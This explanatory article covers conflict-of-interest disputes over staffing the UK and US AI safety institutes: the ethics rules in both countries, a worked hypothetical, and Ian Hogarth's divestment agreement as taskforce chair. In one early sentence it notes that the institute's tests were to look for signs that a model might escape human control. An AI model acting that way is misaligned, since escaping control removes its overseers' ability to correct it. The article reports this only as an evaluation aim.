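# Conflict-of-interest disputes in staffing national AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2025

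## What the institutes do and what counts as a conflict of interest

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks but usually cannot block their release. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Both needed staff who knew from experience how companies train such models and where the models fail. Many people with that experience had worked for an AI company, invested in one, or received research money from donors who also backed one. Several appointments over the next two years led to public disputes about those ties.

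A conflict of interest is a private interest that could influence an official's public decisions. It is "perceived" when a reasonable outsider would suspect influence, whether or not there is any. Neither definition depends on what the official later does, so an official can have a serious conflict and still behave impeccably, and having one is not evidence of misconduct.

### The two institutes

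Both bodies have changed their names, the British one three times:

- April 2023: the UK government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce.
- September 2023: the taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- November 2023: the UK turns the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The US Department of Commerce announces a US AI Safety Institute at one of its agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
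- August 2024: the US institute signs agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to their models before and after release.
- February 2025: the UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: the US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: testing advanced models, doing safety research, and setting up voluntary information sharing between companies, governments and researchers. It was not to regulate, certify models as safe, or take responsibility for release decisions. Its early tests were to cover models' ability to help with cyber-attacks or weapons, harms to society, the strength of safeguards, and signs that a model might escape human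 control. Peter Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, narrowed the institute's scope when he renamed it. He told the chair of the Commons science committee that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

NIST is a standards agency with no authority to license or ban AI models, so the US institute also depends on the companies' consent for early access.

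Conflicts of interest can matter even at an institute that cannot stop a model's release. The UK government justified its institute by arguing that most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies and no outsider could verify the results, so the state should supply tests free of commercial pressure. An institute without legal powers has influence only as far as people believe its findings, and they are less likely to believe them if they suspect bias.

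A private stake could affect each part of the work differently. Testers choose which dangers to look for, how many days to spend trying to break a safeguard, and how to word what they find. They could be lenient in any of these choices without readers of the final report being able to tell. They could also be too harsh, since a shareholder in one laboratory may gain when a rival gets a bad report. General research can affect share values too. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models, which anyone can download, match the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Investors in companies that sell access to closed models have reason to care about that gap.

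Advice to ministers affects the whole industry at once. For example, a recommendation to put duties on the largest developers would raise costs for some companies but not others. The adviser's own stake would be one among thousands, however, and a link between that stake and any single decision would be harder to show.

Access to confidential information is another source of conflict. The institutes can learn what unreleased models do, where their defences are weak and when a company plans to launch them. The UK government proposed its institute as a trusted intermediary partly because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI companies can tell one another. An official there may know things about several companies that their rivals don't, which would be valuable to an investor or a future employer.

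### Four kinds of tie

The clearest tie an official can have to a company is owning shares, options, or a stake in a fund that holds them. The official then gains or loses as the company does, by an amount that can in principle be calculated.

Past employment is a looser connection. A researcher who has sold every share may still have friends at the company, may have helped build the safeguards being tested, and may be reluctant to criticize them. The same job also gave the researcher the expertise that made them worth hiring. The UK institute's more than 100 technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which the institute advertises to recruits.

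A shared funder links the official and the company through a third party. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and argument. Donors linked to it have funded much AI safety research, and some have also invested in AI companies. A researcher whose former institute depended on such grants gains nothing directly when the company prospers, but critics suspect a shared outlook or a wish to stay in favour with donors who may fund the researcher's next project. This is the hardest of the four ties to measure, and it can be hard to distinguish from simply holding an opinion.

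The last source of conflict is the likely next employer. An official who expects to join an AI company in two years has a reason not to annoy it now. The official may have nothing to declare when appointed, because no offer exists and they may not yet have thought of seeking one.

### Why AI researchers hold shares, and why they cannot easily sell

Technology companies pay their staff partly in shares. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a legal opinion on recruiting technologists into government, describes the usual arrangement. The company grants restricted stock units, which "vest", or become shares, in instalments for as long as the employee stays. In the opinion's model case, they vest every quarter for three years. A stock option works similarly but gives only a right to buy shares at a fixed price. People who resign normally keep what has vested and forfeit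 the rest. According to the opinion, start-ups may use such grants more to save cash than to retain staff.

The practice is now so common that it affects whom a government can hire. The Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, planned a "Tech Force" of technologists serving one- or two-year terms, and described the possible loss of unvested stock as an existential challenge to the plan.

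Shares in a listed company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, have a public price, and the owner can sell them within the day. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout 2023 to 2025, and private shares are harder to value and sell. The last known price usually comes from a funding round, which may be months old and in which investors often bought a class of share with better rights than employees have. The company can generally refuse a transfer or claim the first right to buy, and many employees can sell only when it organises a sale. A recruit told to sell before starting may therefore have to wait months or accept a discount. They may also have to give up the shares shortly before their value multiplies. For someone leaving a fast-growing AI company, the forgone gain could easily exceed several years of government salary.

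### What the remedies do

Disclosure means that officials tell their employer, and sometimes the public, what financial interests they hold and who they have worked for. The other remedies depend on it, since a manager cannot keep someone away from a case without knowing about their stake in it. Disclosure alone does not change incentives, because an official who has declared £1 million in shares still gains when the price rises.

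Divestment means selling or giving up a holding so that the official no longer gains or loses from it. It ends the financial tie but does not change the official's friendships, loyalties or career plans.

Recusal means taking no part in a decision that touches one's own interest. The official gives up nothing, and the arrangement suits a large agency with many cases and interchangeable staff. It suits an AI safety institute much less well, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and the specialist who steps aside may be the only person who knows how to run the test. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, was sceptical because an official who advises on AI while holding AI stock may run into the conflict constantly. In the Bush administration, he told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, "this would have been a no-go" (*DOJ clears the way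 for government to hire technologists*, 2026).

A waiver is written permission to act on a matter despite a declared interest. The conflict remains, but a superior has judged it tolerable instead of applying a rule. A waiver is more reassuring if outsiders can read the reasons for it.

Post-employment limits restrict what people may do after they leave, for instance by barring them from lobbying their former colleagues. This makes a former official less useful to a company, which weakens the temptation to be lenient in the hope of a job. Some temptation remains because an AI company may want to hire the person for research rather than lobbying.

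All of these remedies make recruitment harder. President Kennedy warned in 1961, in a passage the Justice Department's lawyers relied on, that overly broad ethics laws keep qualified people out of government. That objection is a serious one for an institute that exists to provide expertise. It is a reason to choose remedies carefully, but it hardly justifies letting a tester keep a large stake in the company being tested.

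### The rules in the United Kingdom

The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019) requires members to ensure that no conflict arises, "or could reasonably be perceived to arise", between their public duties and their private interests, financial or otherwise. At a minimum, they must publicly declare, usually in a register, any interests of their own or of close family that might appear to conflict with their duties. They must leave the room for any matter in which they have a financial interest, but need to withdraw over a non-financial interest only where it might suggest a danger of bias. The test for declaring a non-financial interest is whether a reasonable member of the public would think it might influence what the board member says or does.

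That wording is broad enough to cover all four ties, including the shared funder. It sets no threshold below which a shareholding doesn't matter, and it imposes no general duty to sell. The UK government tells applicants for public appointments to consider any shares they hold in companies that provide services to government, and adds that many conflicts can be resolved satisfactorily once declared. In practice, the outcome is therefore negotiated. At DSIT, the permanent secretary, the senior civil servant who runs the department, approves the arrangements for its appointees. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the taskforce in 2023, reached an agreement with the department this way.

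The Code applies to non-executive board members. The UK institute is a directorate inside a department, and most of its researchers are civil servants who sit on no board. Civil service rules require them to declare shareholdings that they could further through their official position, and to follow the department's instructions on keeping, managing or selling them. DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy operates within those rules. For ordinary staff, the outcome therefore depends on a manager's instruction, which the public will not normally see.

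The Code's only provision on later jobs is that each body should have its own rules. It does forbid members to use official information for private gain, and their duty of confidence continues after they leave. The business appointment rules require civil servants to seek approval for certain outside jobs for up to two years after leaving. The department, or an outside adviser for the most senior people, can attach conditions such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying, but breaking them carries no criminal penalty.

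### The rules in the United States

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The law also counts the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor children and general partners, of any organisation that employs the official, and of anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job or has an arrangement about one. Taking part includes advising and investigating as well as deciding, so an institute's lack of power over releases is not a defence.

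*Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines these terms. A "particular matter" focuses on specific people or on a discrete and identifiable class. A rule that applies only to meat-packing companies qualifies, while a safety rule for every employer in the country does not. By the same reasoning, a test of one company's model is a particular matter, guidance written for the few developers of advanced models probably is too, and a broad strategy for AI across the economy is not. The matter must also have a "direct and predictable" effect on the financial interest, which requires a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss of any size.

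Some interests are exempt because, in the words of *Purpose*, the opening section of the same regulations, they are "too remote or too inconsequential" to affect an official's work. The limits cover the combined holdings of the official, spouse and minor children:

| Holding | Most the family may own while the official takes part |
|---|---|
| Diversified mutual funds | No limit |
| Mutual funds that concentrate on the affected sector | $50,000 |
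| Listed shares in companies that are parties to the matter | $15,000 |
| Listed shares in affected companies, parties or not | $25,000 |
| Shares in a private company | No exemption |

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes these rules, raised the limit for parties from $5,000 to $15,000 in *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002). Its list of rulemakings, *Public Participation Opportunities*, includes no change to the share exemptions in 2026. The last row of the table matters most for AI, because an official with $14,000 of Alphabet stock may test a Google model, but one with $500 of stock in a private laboratory needs a waiver to test that laboratory's model. The limits apply throughout a project, so an official whose listed shares rise above $15,000 partway through must stop, sell the excess or seek a waiver.

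There are two kinds of waiver. Any employee may fully disclose an interest and ask the official responsible for the appointment to determine in advance and in writing that it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the employee's integrity. Temporary members of advisory committees can receive a waiver under a looser test, if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone may request a copy of either kind of waiver, though the agency can withhold parts of it. The White House used waivers for AI policy work in 2025.

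Past employers fall under a separate rule on impartiality, *Personal and business relationships* (2025) in the Code of Federal Regulations, usually cited as 5 CFR 2635.502. It covers only matters with specific parties. An employee has a "covered relationship" with anyone he or she worked for in the last year. If that former employer is a party to a matter and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the employee's impartiality, the employee must stay out of the matter until one year after resigning. An ethics official can authorise participation if the government's interest in it outweighs the concern about appearances. The factors include how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the employee has, and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. The rule expressly excludes the employee's reputation for honesty from consideration. The authorisation need not be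 in writing unless the employee asks, and most employees don't have to file a written record when they recuse themselves, so outsiders may find no record of either.

A longer bar applies to employees who received an unusual payoff from a former employer before entering government. *Extraordinary payments from former employers*, an earlier text of the neighbouring rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to stay out of that employer's matters for two years. The current regulations call such a payoff a "covered payment". Specially accelerating the vesting of a departing researcher's shares might well trigger this bar.

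The rule mostly does not cover ties through a shared funder. In a test of a company's model, the company is a party but its investors ordinarily are not, so an official once supported by an investor's grants has no covered relationship with anyone in the matter. Under a catch-all clause, employees can raise other circumstances that worry them. The regulation's example is an official who tests a jet engine while a lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. Friendships within the small field of AI research could raise the same question. But under a note in the rule, nobody should have to withdraw because of political, religious or moral views, so the rule is poorly suited to excluding someone whose only link to a company is a philosophy shared with its backers.

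Section 208 covers a prospective employer once an official begins job talks with it, but not when the official has only a vague expectation of a job there. *Mitigating contractor risks from hiring federal employees on "deferred resignation"*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, describes a one-year ban on senior officials communicating with their former agency after they leave. Officials who approve or oversee government contracts also may not take pay from the contractor concerned for a year. Testing a model under a voluntary agreement is not a purchase, so this stricter rule would not ordinarily apply to the people who run the test.

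Agencies use financial reports to apply these rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*, most high-ranking officials file public reports each year and report certain transactions in between, while some rank-and-file employees file confidentially. A technical specialist below the senior ranks would usually file confidentially, if at all. In July 2026 OGE exempted certain career employees from reporting requirements.

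### One researcher, two institutes

In a hypothetical case, a researcher resigns after three years at a private AI company. She holds vested shares worth about $2 million at the last funding round's price and has no unvested units. A month later she joins a safety institute, where her manager asks her to test the company's next model before its release.

In London she declares the shares to DSIT. A reasonable outsider would see a conflict, and if she were a board member the Code would require her to withdraw. Since she is a civil servant, the department decides. It could tell her to sell, let her keep the shares and work on other companies' models, or let her run the test under supervision. The last option would be hard to defend, but no statute rules it out. Even if she sold, her three years at the company would still be a concern, and there is no fixed period after which they stop mattering.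 One manager might wait a year before assigning her the test, while another might assign it next week, reasoning that nobody else understands the model so well.

In Washington, section 208 applies at once, because running the test is personal and substantial participation in a matter that concerns one named company. Her lawyer could argue that any effect on the share price is speculative, since the test is voluntary and cannot block the release. That argument might work for a routine repeat of an old benchmark, but it is weak for a test that could reveal that the model helps people build weapons, and a mistake would expose her to criminal penalties. No exemption covers private shares, and a waiver would require someone to certify that $2 million is not a substantial interest. She would therefore have to recuse herself or sell the shares. If her agency directs her to sell, she may be able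 to defer the tax on her gains, but only if she obtains an official certificate before the sale.

If she finds a buyer, the criminal bar no longer applies, but the impartiality rule's one-year restriction on matters involving a former employer still has eleven months left. In a similar example from the regulation, a Securities and Exchange Commission investigator who has cut all financial ties with a brokerage might still be unable to join an insider-trading inquiry into it, but could perhaps review one of its routine filings. An ethics official could likewise keep her off a sensitive pre-release test but let her work on a minor one. After the year ends, her old job alone no longer requires her to step aside. But the catch-all clause has no time limit, so a close friendship with whoever runs the team behind the model could still be a reason to keep her off the test.

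If she cannot sell, testing only the company's rivals may not solve the problem, because Section 208 also covers matters in which her company is not a party but stands to gain or lose. In the regulations' example, a drug adviser who owns $20,000 of stock in a competitor of the applicant may take part only because the stock is listed and falls under the $25,000 limit. That exemption does not cover the researcher's private shares. She would also have to stand aside from a rival's test if a bad result for the rival would directly and predictably benefit her company, and with so few companies at the frontier, that could rule her out of most of the work.

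The rules apply differently again if she has taken leave from the company instead of resigning. The Justice Department concluded in March 2026 that Tech Force members could keep vesting stock units while in government without violating the separate ban on outside pay for official work. Its opinion assumed that the employer was a large listed company with many lines of business, that members held non-policy jobs, and that they recused themselves from everything affecting the employer. It did not address start-ups. A researcher on leave from a private AI laboratory would not fit those assumptions. Because she would still be the laboratory's employee, section 208 would also treat its entire financial interest as her own.

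## Ian Hogarth's investments and the UK taskforce

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, owned shares in Anthropic and several other AI companies when the UK government made him chair of its new taskforce in June 2023. He agreed to sell the holdings that overlapped with the job, at a price that denied him any later gain. The government announced straight away that it had an agreement with him but took 16 months to publish the terms. Two parliamentary committees asked about the agreement in the meantime. Neither accused Hogarth of misusing the post, but members of both were uneasy about having to trust the government's account of terms they could not see.

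### A promise of "mitigations"

The UK government announced Hogarth's appointment as chair on 18 June 2023 in a press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He would report directly to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and to the technology secretary. The taskforce had an initial £100 million. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce and gave it similar authority to make decisions quickly. AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. The chair would therefore have influence over spending and policy, and early knowledge of the companies' products.

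The government addressed Hogarth's investments in the notes for editors at the end of the release. He had agreed to "a series of mitigations", which included selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT) or safety tools for them. The government promised regular checks as the taskforce's work developed, but it did not name the companies or set a date for the sales. It described the mitigations as "being put in place" with effect from the start of his role. A hurried reader could take this to mean that he had already sold the holdings, but six months later he had not finished selling them.

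### Hogarth before the Lords

On 12 September 2023, Hogarth gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The four witnesses also included Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, which develops open image and language models. Hogarth had invested in the company, and Brooks told the peers that it particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment. Neither man's appearance was improper, but the field has so few companies and experts that a chair with investments in it was bound to keep meeting people from companies he had invested in.

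Late in the session, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked how the government was managing Hogarth's conflicts, especially those from "the business that is still investing" in start-ups, which meant Plural. Hogarth answered only about his own portfolio and named no companies. He said he and Sarah Munby, the permanent secretary at DSIT, had reviewed all his investments, identified those within the taskforce's scope, and agreed on steps such as divestment. He called this "a reasonably expensive thing to do" and saw some lunacy in giving up valuable shares for an unpaid job. The terms for Plural were not published for another year.

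Stowell thought that publishing as much as possible would protect both Hogarth and the public, and said she might write to the department to suggest it. Hogarth welcomed the scrutiny but said that the companies were commercial organisations, and that the way they were handling the sales was a reason to wait until everything was finished.

His other answers that day give little sign that he was promoting Anthropic and Stability AI, in which he held shares, though one afternoon's evidence cannot prove that he was impartial. He said that AI was underhyped, a view that would suit an AI investor, but he based this on a 100-million-fold growth in the computing power given to models over a decade, and events have since borne him out. He criticised both closed and open models. He complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data it had used to train GPT-4, and asked whether the state should feed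 taxpayers' data into systems run by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. He also warned that criminals had adapted some open image models to produce child sexual abuse material. He praised some of Stability AI's work but said that its openness was also a business strategy.

### "We just have to take your word for it"

Stowell wrote to Munby on 22 September to ask for details. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement setting out the measures, but that she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive. She instead offered a summary, in which she said that the taskforce followed the same conflict-of-interest procedures as the rest of the department and that the business appointment rules would apply to Hogarth when his term ended. She said that she and Hogarth had examined his direct and indirect holdings in detail and were arranging a remedy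 for each that suited the business and the kind of stake he had in it. She also offered to meet Stowell.

Most of this restated the press release. The new information was that a signed document existed and that Munby had looked at Hogarth's indirect holdings, such as stakes held through a fund, as well as shares in his own name. Stowell wrote to Munby again on 30 November, and the Lords committee discussed the matter with Munby in private.

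Munby was more forthcoming on 13 December, when she appeared before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee with Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The Labour MP Rebecca Long Bailey asked what the department had done about conflicts among the institute's leaders. Donelan argued that conflicts came with the expertise. She said she had heard it alleged that everyone who understood the most advanced AI could fit into one train carriage, and that a candidate without any conflicts would have nothing to do with AI.

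Munby said that the department first defined the scope of the taskforce's work, and Hogarth agreed to sell everything he held within that scope. For each holding, he would receive its value as of the day of his appointment, however long the sale took, so he could not profit from anything he did or learned as chair. She said that this came at "a significant personal cost" to him. She had gone through every line of his portfolio with him and was satisfied that the approach was robust. The department was adapting it for other members of the taskforce, with terms that depended on how much influence each had over policy.

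Long Bailey asked whether the department would publish a declaration of interests. Munby said that it would not usually go beyond its normal practice for civil servants and public appointments, though it might give further details once the sales were complete. She said running updates could be "market moving" where someone had a large holding in a private company. Long Bailey concluded that MPs just had to take Munby's word for it. Munby agreed that this was "ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government usually works".

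That answer was candid and, for most civil servants, accurate. Unlike most of them, however, Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister on an industry in which he had invested. The Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, which DSIT later cited as the basis for his declaration, also requires members to declare relevant interests publicly. By the department's later reasoning, then, normal practice for an appointee like him included a public declaration as well as an assurance from the permanent secretary.

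### What the Lords concluded

The Lords committee's February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, noted that Hogarth and his investment firm had invested in businesses directly associated with the policy area he was to lead. The committee praised his public service, acknowledged his financial loss, and said it was reassured by the government's seriousness. It also said there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in government policy.

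The committee had a reason to raise the matter. In April 2023 ministers had described the taskforce as a way to speed up British AI capability and encourage adoption. By the end of the year, the committee found, the government's main focus had moved to safety. Critics feared that safety rules would burden small developers more than large ones, and the same report warned of a growing risk of regulatory capture. On that view, a shareholder in Anthropic could benefit from the change. But Sunak announced the summit on AI safety on 7 June, before Hogarth took up his post, so the shift had begun without him. (Ministers were presumably talking to him by then, so the order of events is helpful evidence rather than proof.)

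The peers' conclusion means only that nobody had put forward evidence of a link, not that an investigation had ruled one out. Their inquiry was about language models, and conflicts of interest took up eight paragraphs of the report. They heard from Hogarth in public and Munby in private, but did not check each of the taskforce's decisions to see whom it had helped. Nothing published since has contradicted their conclusion.

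The committee criticised the government for setting no deadline to confirm that the mitigations were complete, and for telling the public too little about the types of mitigation it was using. The peers accepted that privacy mattered but thought that more openness at the start would have answered many of the questions about the integrity of the government's work. They also thought it would help appointees respond to such questions directly. For high-profile AI posts, they recommended that the government publish high-level information about the types of mitigation, then state publicly within six months of appointment that these were complete.

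The six-month deadline that the Lords later proposed would have fallen in mid-December 2023, counting from Hogarth's appointment. That was almost exactly when Munby told the Commons committee that the sales "will take place". The government had not broken the deadline, since it had not yet been proposed, but it would have been hard to meet because the sales were unfinished. A statement listing which steps were complete and which were not would have served nearly as well.

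After the government responded to the report, Stowell (2024) wrote to Donelan on 2 May. She was disappointed that ministers had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards against regulatory capture, which in her view needed to "go beyond declaring interests". She warned that even an unfounded perception of closeness between AI policy and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust. She did not raise the six-month statement again in the letter. By then Hogarth had been chair for almost eleven months without a public declaration of his interests.

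### The terms

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) first published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* on 18 October 2024, 16 months after his appointment and ten months later than the Lords' timetable would have allowed. A general election had changed the government in between. The delay also affected other appointees, since the department's collection of such declarations, *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024), had appeared only four days earlier.

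The register dates the agreement from 14 June 2023. It sorts his investments as follows:

| Holding | Within the taskforce's scope? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Sold |
| Conjecture | Yes | Sold |
| Lakera | Yes | Sold |
| Stability AI | Yes | Arrangements to prevent any personal gain |
| Faculty | No | Sold anyway |
| Other declared holdings, not named | No | No restrictions |

The first four companies fit the description in the original press release. Anthropic and Stability AI build foundation models, Conjecture is a start-up that works on AI safety, and Lakera sells security tools for language models. DSIT gave no reason for Hogarth's sale of his stake in Faculty, a British AI company. It also did not explain why he gave up his gains from Stability AI instead of selling the shares, or how he gave them up. An owner who cannot find a buyer for private shares might, for instance,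 promise any proceeds to charity. The owner would remain a shareholder but would have about as little hope of profit as after a sale.

Hogarth also agreed to take no part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass non-public information from his role to outside interests. The published recusal covers only procurement and does not mention whose models the taskforce tested or what Hogarth told ministers. American law would have barred him from any test of an Anthropic model until he had sold his shares or obtained a waiver. The British arrangement let him carry out all his duties from the first day and relied on the terms of sale to prevent his financial interests from affecting his work.

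He also remained a general partner at Plural. He agreed to stay out of the firm's decisions to invest in or sell companies directly within the institute's scope, and to have no direct economic interest in those companies. The terms make an exception where he counts as a minority passive investor in a collective fund. His other declared roles include chair of Phasecraft and board member of Proxima Fusion. He declared that his spouse runs Supercritical, a carbon-removal start-up, and has investments that the department judged out of scope.

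### How the price rule works

The most unusual term fixed the price of Hogarth's shares at their June 2023 value. An official who has to sell shares would ordinarily receive their price on the day of the sale. Until then, the official would gain from any decision that made the company more valuable, and in a fast-rising market would also gain by delaying the sale.

A hypothetical investor owns $100,000 of Anthropic shares when he is appointed in June 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times report, puts Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of that year. If the company is still worth $4 billion in June and is worth $12 billion when his sale is completed a year later, his shares would fetch $300,000 on the open market. Under Hogarth's terms, he would receive $100,000 however much the value had risen. Because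 this amount was fixed before he started work, he could not increase it by praising the company, giving it good test results or delaying the sale.

The buyer gains the other $200,000 by acquiring the shares at last year's price, so the rule works properly only if the buyer is independent of the seller. DSIT has not published who bought Hogarth's shares or when, and outsiders depend on Munby's checks for this and much else.

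The rule protects less well against a fall in value. If Anthropic had dropped to $2 billion, the hypothetical investor's shares would be worth $50,000, and few people would pay him $100,000 for them. Unless a buyer had committed to the price in advance, he would still have reason to hope that the company did not collapse before he sold. DSIT said the aim was to ensure that Hogarth received no economic benefit from events after his appointment. It did not say what would happen if the shares lost value, though this hardly mattered in Anthropic's case.

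As of May 2026, the company could soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times its value in early 2023, according to the same New York Times report. At that valuation, the hypothetical investor's $100,000 would have grown to $22.5 million if he had kept it. The true figure would be lower because Anthropic kept issuing new shares to raise money, which reduced the fraction existing shareholders owned. Hogarth told the newspaper that selling had been "expensive" but right, and that it was not a trivial decision for someone with a mortgage. *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (Kornaraki, 2026), a HuffPost Greece article, put his loss at no less than $10 million. The size of his stake is unpublished, but ignoring new share issues, that estimate is compatible with a holding worth only about $45,000 in early 2023.

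These sums are the best evidence that the agreement placed a real constraint on Hogarth. A chair who wanted to profit from his position would not have accepted it. Of the agreement's terms, the government could most easily have explained the price rule in June 2023, since it could have done so in one sentence without naming a company or revealing an amount.

### What the rule leaves in place

Fixing the price ended Hogarth's financial interest in the shares he sold. But he remained a professional investor, and the rest of his career may matter more than those holdings.

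Partners in venture capital firms usually receive a share of the profits from the firm's successful investments. Hogarth stays out of Plural's decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope, but his colleagues can still make such investments, and the exception for passive stakes in a fund might leave him with a small financial interest in them. The amounts could be trivial, but DSIT has not published the information needed to judge.

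Companies outside the scope pose a subtler problem. Many start-ups build their products on models made by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and a new model can make such a product much better or unnecessary. The institute tests models before release, so its chair may know that such a change is coming. Hogarth promised not to share non-public information with outside interests, but he is a partner in one himself, and he cannot forget what he knows when deciding whether to back a start-up. Barring him from all AI investments at Plural would have solved this, but the government might have lost its chair, since he was doing the taskforce job unpaid on top of his ordinary work.

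The unnamed holdings raise a similar question about which companies the department considered in scope. An appointee can reasonably keep shares in businesses unrelated to the work, but AI may affect almost any technology company, and the taskforce's scope was still developing. Hogarth sold his stake in Faculty even though the department considered it out of scope, which suggests that the boundary was debatable in at least one case.

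The rules also leave a gap around future investments. Hogarth may not hold investments directly related to the institute's work while he is chair. After he leaves, the business appointment rules apply, but these mainly govern jobs and would not obviously stop him from buying shares. Founders can often choose whose money to take, so a chair who expects to return to AI investing full time has some reason to stay on good terms with them, much as an official might with a company they hope to work for.

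Hogarth's reputation is also at stake, though it is unclear whether this would make him more lenient or stricter with the companies. Being known for building a respected institute would help him as an investor, and an institute that went easy on the companies would soon lose that respect. A reputation for exaggerating dangers would not help him either. Any chair would have such motives, and divestment would not remove them.

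### The case for keeping the terms private

The most specific of the government's reasons for withholding the agreement was commercial. News that a well-informed investor is selling private shares could lower their price, even if he is selling only because of a government job. Buyers who know that someone must sell can also hold out for a discount. The companies and their other shareholders, who had not agreed to take on public roles, would bear part of the losses.

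Privacy was also a reason not to publish a list of Hogarth's investments. He was unpaid, and the list would have exposed his family's finances. Donelan's point about the train carriage also supports this position, because a government with only a few people to choose from should avoid deterring many of them. The normal process also provided a real check, because a senior civil servant with no stake in the outcome had examined the whole portfolio.

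These arguments justify keeping some details confidential, such as the size of each holding and the progress of a sale, but they are a much weaker defence of publishing nothing. Potential buyers could already read in the June 2023 press release that Hogarth would sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models. At least some of his investments were also public, since the Lords could cite his own website and a public business database for them. The register that finally appeared contains no amounts, buyers or dates of sale. In the summer of 2023, the department could have published the price rule, the procurement recusal and the limits on his work at Plural without affecting anybody's share price, then added each company's name once its sale closed.

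Ministers acted faster in 2026, when Matt Clifford, who chaired another government research body, took a job at Anthropic. McDonald (2026) set out Clifford's recusal terms to a Commons committee 16 days after the public learned of the job.

The delay also hurt Hogarth. He had given up a potential fortune under stricter terms than most officials face, but the government would not let him show the public the agreement for 16 months. Stowell had predicted this problem at the first hearing.

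### Hogarth's term and the chair since 2025

The register also disclosed that Hogarth's first term would end on 11 December 2024. Krupa and Hersey (2024) reported this in *Appointment of UK AI safety institute's chief due to end in December* on the day the register appeared. The public therefore saw the safeguards for an 18-month appointment when less than eight weeks of it remained. Stowell wrote to Munby again on 29 October. The committee's index, *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby* (2024), lists the letter but does not give its subject.

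The government reappointed Hogarth from 12 December 2024 and updated the register the following February. The new entry gave 9 December 2025 as the end of his term, but he stayed on after that date. The New York Times described him as chair in May 2026, and the AI Security Institute's website still listed him as chair in June. The register's update history stops in February 2025, so it does not record the extension or show whether the terms of his agreement changed.

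Several of the institute's other leaders changed during 2026. Henry de Zoete became director in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The same article described DSIT, whose permanent secretary had approved Hogarth's agreement, as a scrapped department. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a vice-chair but named no new chair. At the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the institute's directors, a role separate from chair. Hogarth therefore still appears to be chair in December 2026, a year after the last end date the government published for his term.

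## Researchers and advisers at the UK institute

The public eventually learned which shares Hogarth had to sell, but it has learned much less about the people who worked with him. Several of them came from AI companies or from research groups that shared funders with an AI company. Journalists began to question those ties in September 2023. A few months later, the Lords committee warned that officials could come to depend on a narrow pool of experts. The government replied that researchers had to declare any conflicts when they joined.

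### The first advisers, researchers and partners

The taskforce published two progress reports before the AI safety summit of November 2023. The first, DSIT's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), came out on 7 September, eleven weeks after Hogarth started. In it, he wrote that "a neutral third party" had to test advanced models, because otherwise the companies would be assessing their own.

He also named seven members of an advisory board. Three worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, a government scientific adviser and former venture capitalist. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, brought experience of the health service. The other three had closer links to AI research and business. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had founded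 the Mila research institute in Montreal. Paul Christiano had run a team at OpenAI and then co-founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, had co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and was Sunak's joint representative for the summit.

Yarin Gal became research director and remained an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, had the narrower job of helping to plan the research programme before the summit. Hogarth did not name most of the other researchers, but said they had experience at two companies, Microsoft and DeepMind, and at three groups that study AI safety: the Center for Human Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

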